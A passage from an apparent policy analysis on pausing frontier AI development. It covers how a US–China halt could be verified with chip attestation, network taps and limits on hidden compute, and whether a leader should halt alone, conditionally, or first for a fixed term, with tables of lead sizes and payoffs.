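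Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. Trump rejected Amodei's call for pacing in September, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly, according to the blogger Alberto.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A further exchange was due by November. Neither country promised to slow development or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because each side would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly.

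### How to verify a halt

Verification is easier between companies in one country than between countries. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the government would be enough for American companies. Software could strengthen the auditors' checks. For example, a secure area of a chip can certify which program it is running, and a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company prove a fact about its computations without revealing the rest. A company would probably have to tamper physically with its own data centre to defeat these measures.

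A government could attempt that kind of tampering, so the project wants hardware checks for an international agreement. One option is a network tap, a device that measures how much data moves between chips. Chips usually exchange much more data when training a model than when serving customers, so inspectors could tell the two apart without reading the data. The project also wants ways to convert data centres quickly so that they can run existing models but not train new ones.

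No device can monitor a chip that inspectors don't know about. The project calls this hidden capacity "dark compute" and urges governments to limit it now, before an agreement exists. Anthropic attached a similar condition to its June statement. As Sloan quotes it, verification would have to show that a bad actor couldn't use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

The halt's wording also affects how easily anyone can check it. Inspectors can confirm that a large cluster is idle or serves only customers, but it would be far harder to confirm that a company had stopped all capability research, since much of that is people thinking and running small experiments. A conditional commitment should therefore probably cover large training runs first, even though this would leave part of the step hazard in place.

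### Halting alone or waiting for others

An agreement with China could take years, and developers would add to the cumulative risk in the meantime. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, one year of negotiation adds 0.12, more than the whole 10 percent allowance. A purely conditional commitment therefore permits unlimited overshoot if the others never join.

Felstead quotes Anthropic's reply that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown could even leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

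For a whole country, the answer depends on the size of its lead. The table uses the two estimates of the American lead given earlier. The AI Futures Project's estimate is a range of four to eight months, so the table uses the midpoint of six, on the assumption that the lead shrinks steadily over the year China would need to catch up. The last row uses a smaller, hypothetical lead for readers who think both estimates are too high.

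| Estimate | Lead at the start | Lead after a three-month halt | Lead after a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Smaller lead | 3 months | None | China up to 3 months ahead |

The larger estimates may be overstated. The project's estimate of a year assumes that Chinese companies would slow down without newer American models to learn from, but they might be better able to advance on their own. China might also erase the lead by stealing the most advanced models soon after they are built. The project itself warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government.

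Theft is a weak argument against halting, though, because if China can steal each new model, racing doesn't preserve the lead either, and it produces more dangerous models to steal. In the project's view, a country that slowed down while it improved its security might end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. The case against halting alone is stronger if Chinese companies are close behind through their own work.

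Alberto thinks the lead is safer than these figures suggest and that China is too far behind for pacing to threaten Western leadership. Only an actual halt can test these estimates, so the first one should be short enough that the West would keep its lead even if the pessimistic figures are right.

### Halting first for a fixed term

A developer or country could combine the two approaches by halting first for, say, three months and extending the halt only if others had joined by then. The AI Futures Project supports something close to this for the United States. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

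The payoffs from the start of this section give a rough idea of when going first is worthwhile. Suppose they are monthly amounts over a year. Both sides race at first, and the leader can either halt for three months or offer a conditional commitment and keep racing until the other side accepts. If the other side accepts, both halt for the remaining nine months.

| | Others join after three months | Others never join |
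|---|---|---|
| Halt first | 0 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 27 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 9 |
| Offer only | 1 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 30 | 1 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 12 |

Halting first loses three points whether or not the others join, and a successful agreement is worth 18. It is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the others join by more than one in six. If they would accept the offer anyway, or would refuse regardless, the early halt gains nothing in this game. The calculation omits any lasting loss of market position, which would raise this threshold, and the value of safety research during the halt, which would lower it. On Gan's assumption, three months of research would reduce later hazard by about 23 percent.

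It is uncertain whether one company's example persuades its rivals. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, but that step required little of OpenAI. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on the same day that Altman and Brockman called for shared limits, and their proposal included no new pause by OpenAI.

The leader can make its example more persuasive by publishing its terms at the start. These should state what it has stopped, which developers must join and by when, what counts as joining, and who will check. If the terms were vague, the leader could later claim that nobody had met them. It should also let inspectors in from the first day, because rivals won't match a halt they can't see.

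A fixed-term halt also has to end before the allowance runs out. If a developer halts only once the allowance is exhausted and resumes after three months because nobody joined, it breaks the limit, even if its offer was reasonable. It is better to go first in one of the earlier warning bands, when the developer can still resume without exceeding the allowance. In the illustrative schedule above, the band that requires approval for each frontier run begins at 0.04, with 0.065 of the allowance left. If existing models add 0.002 a month, a three-month halt at that point would use 0.006 of the remainder.
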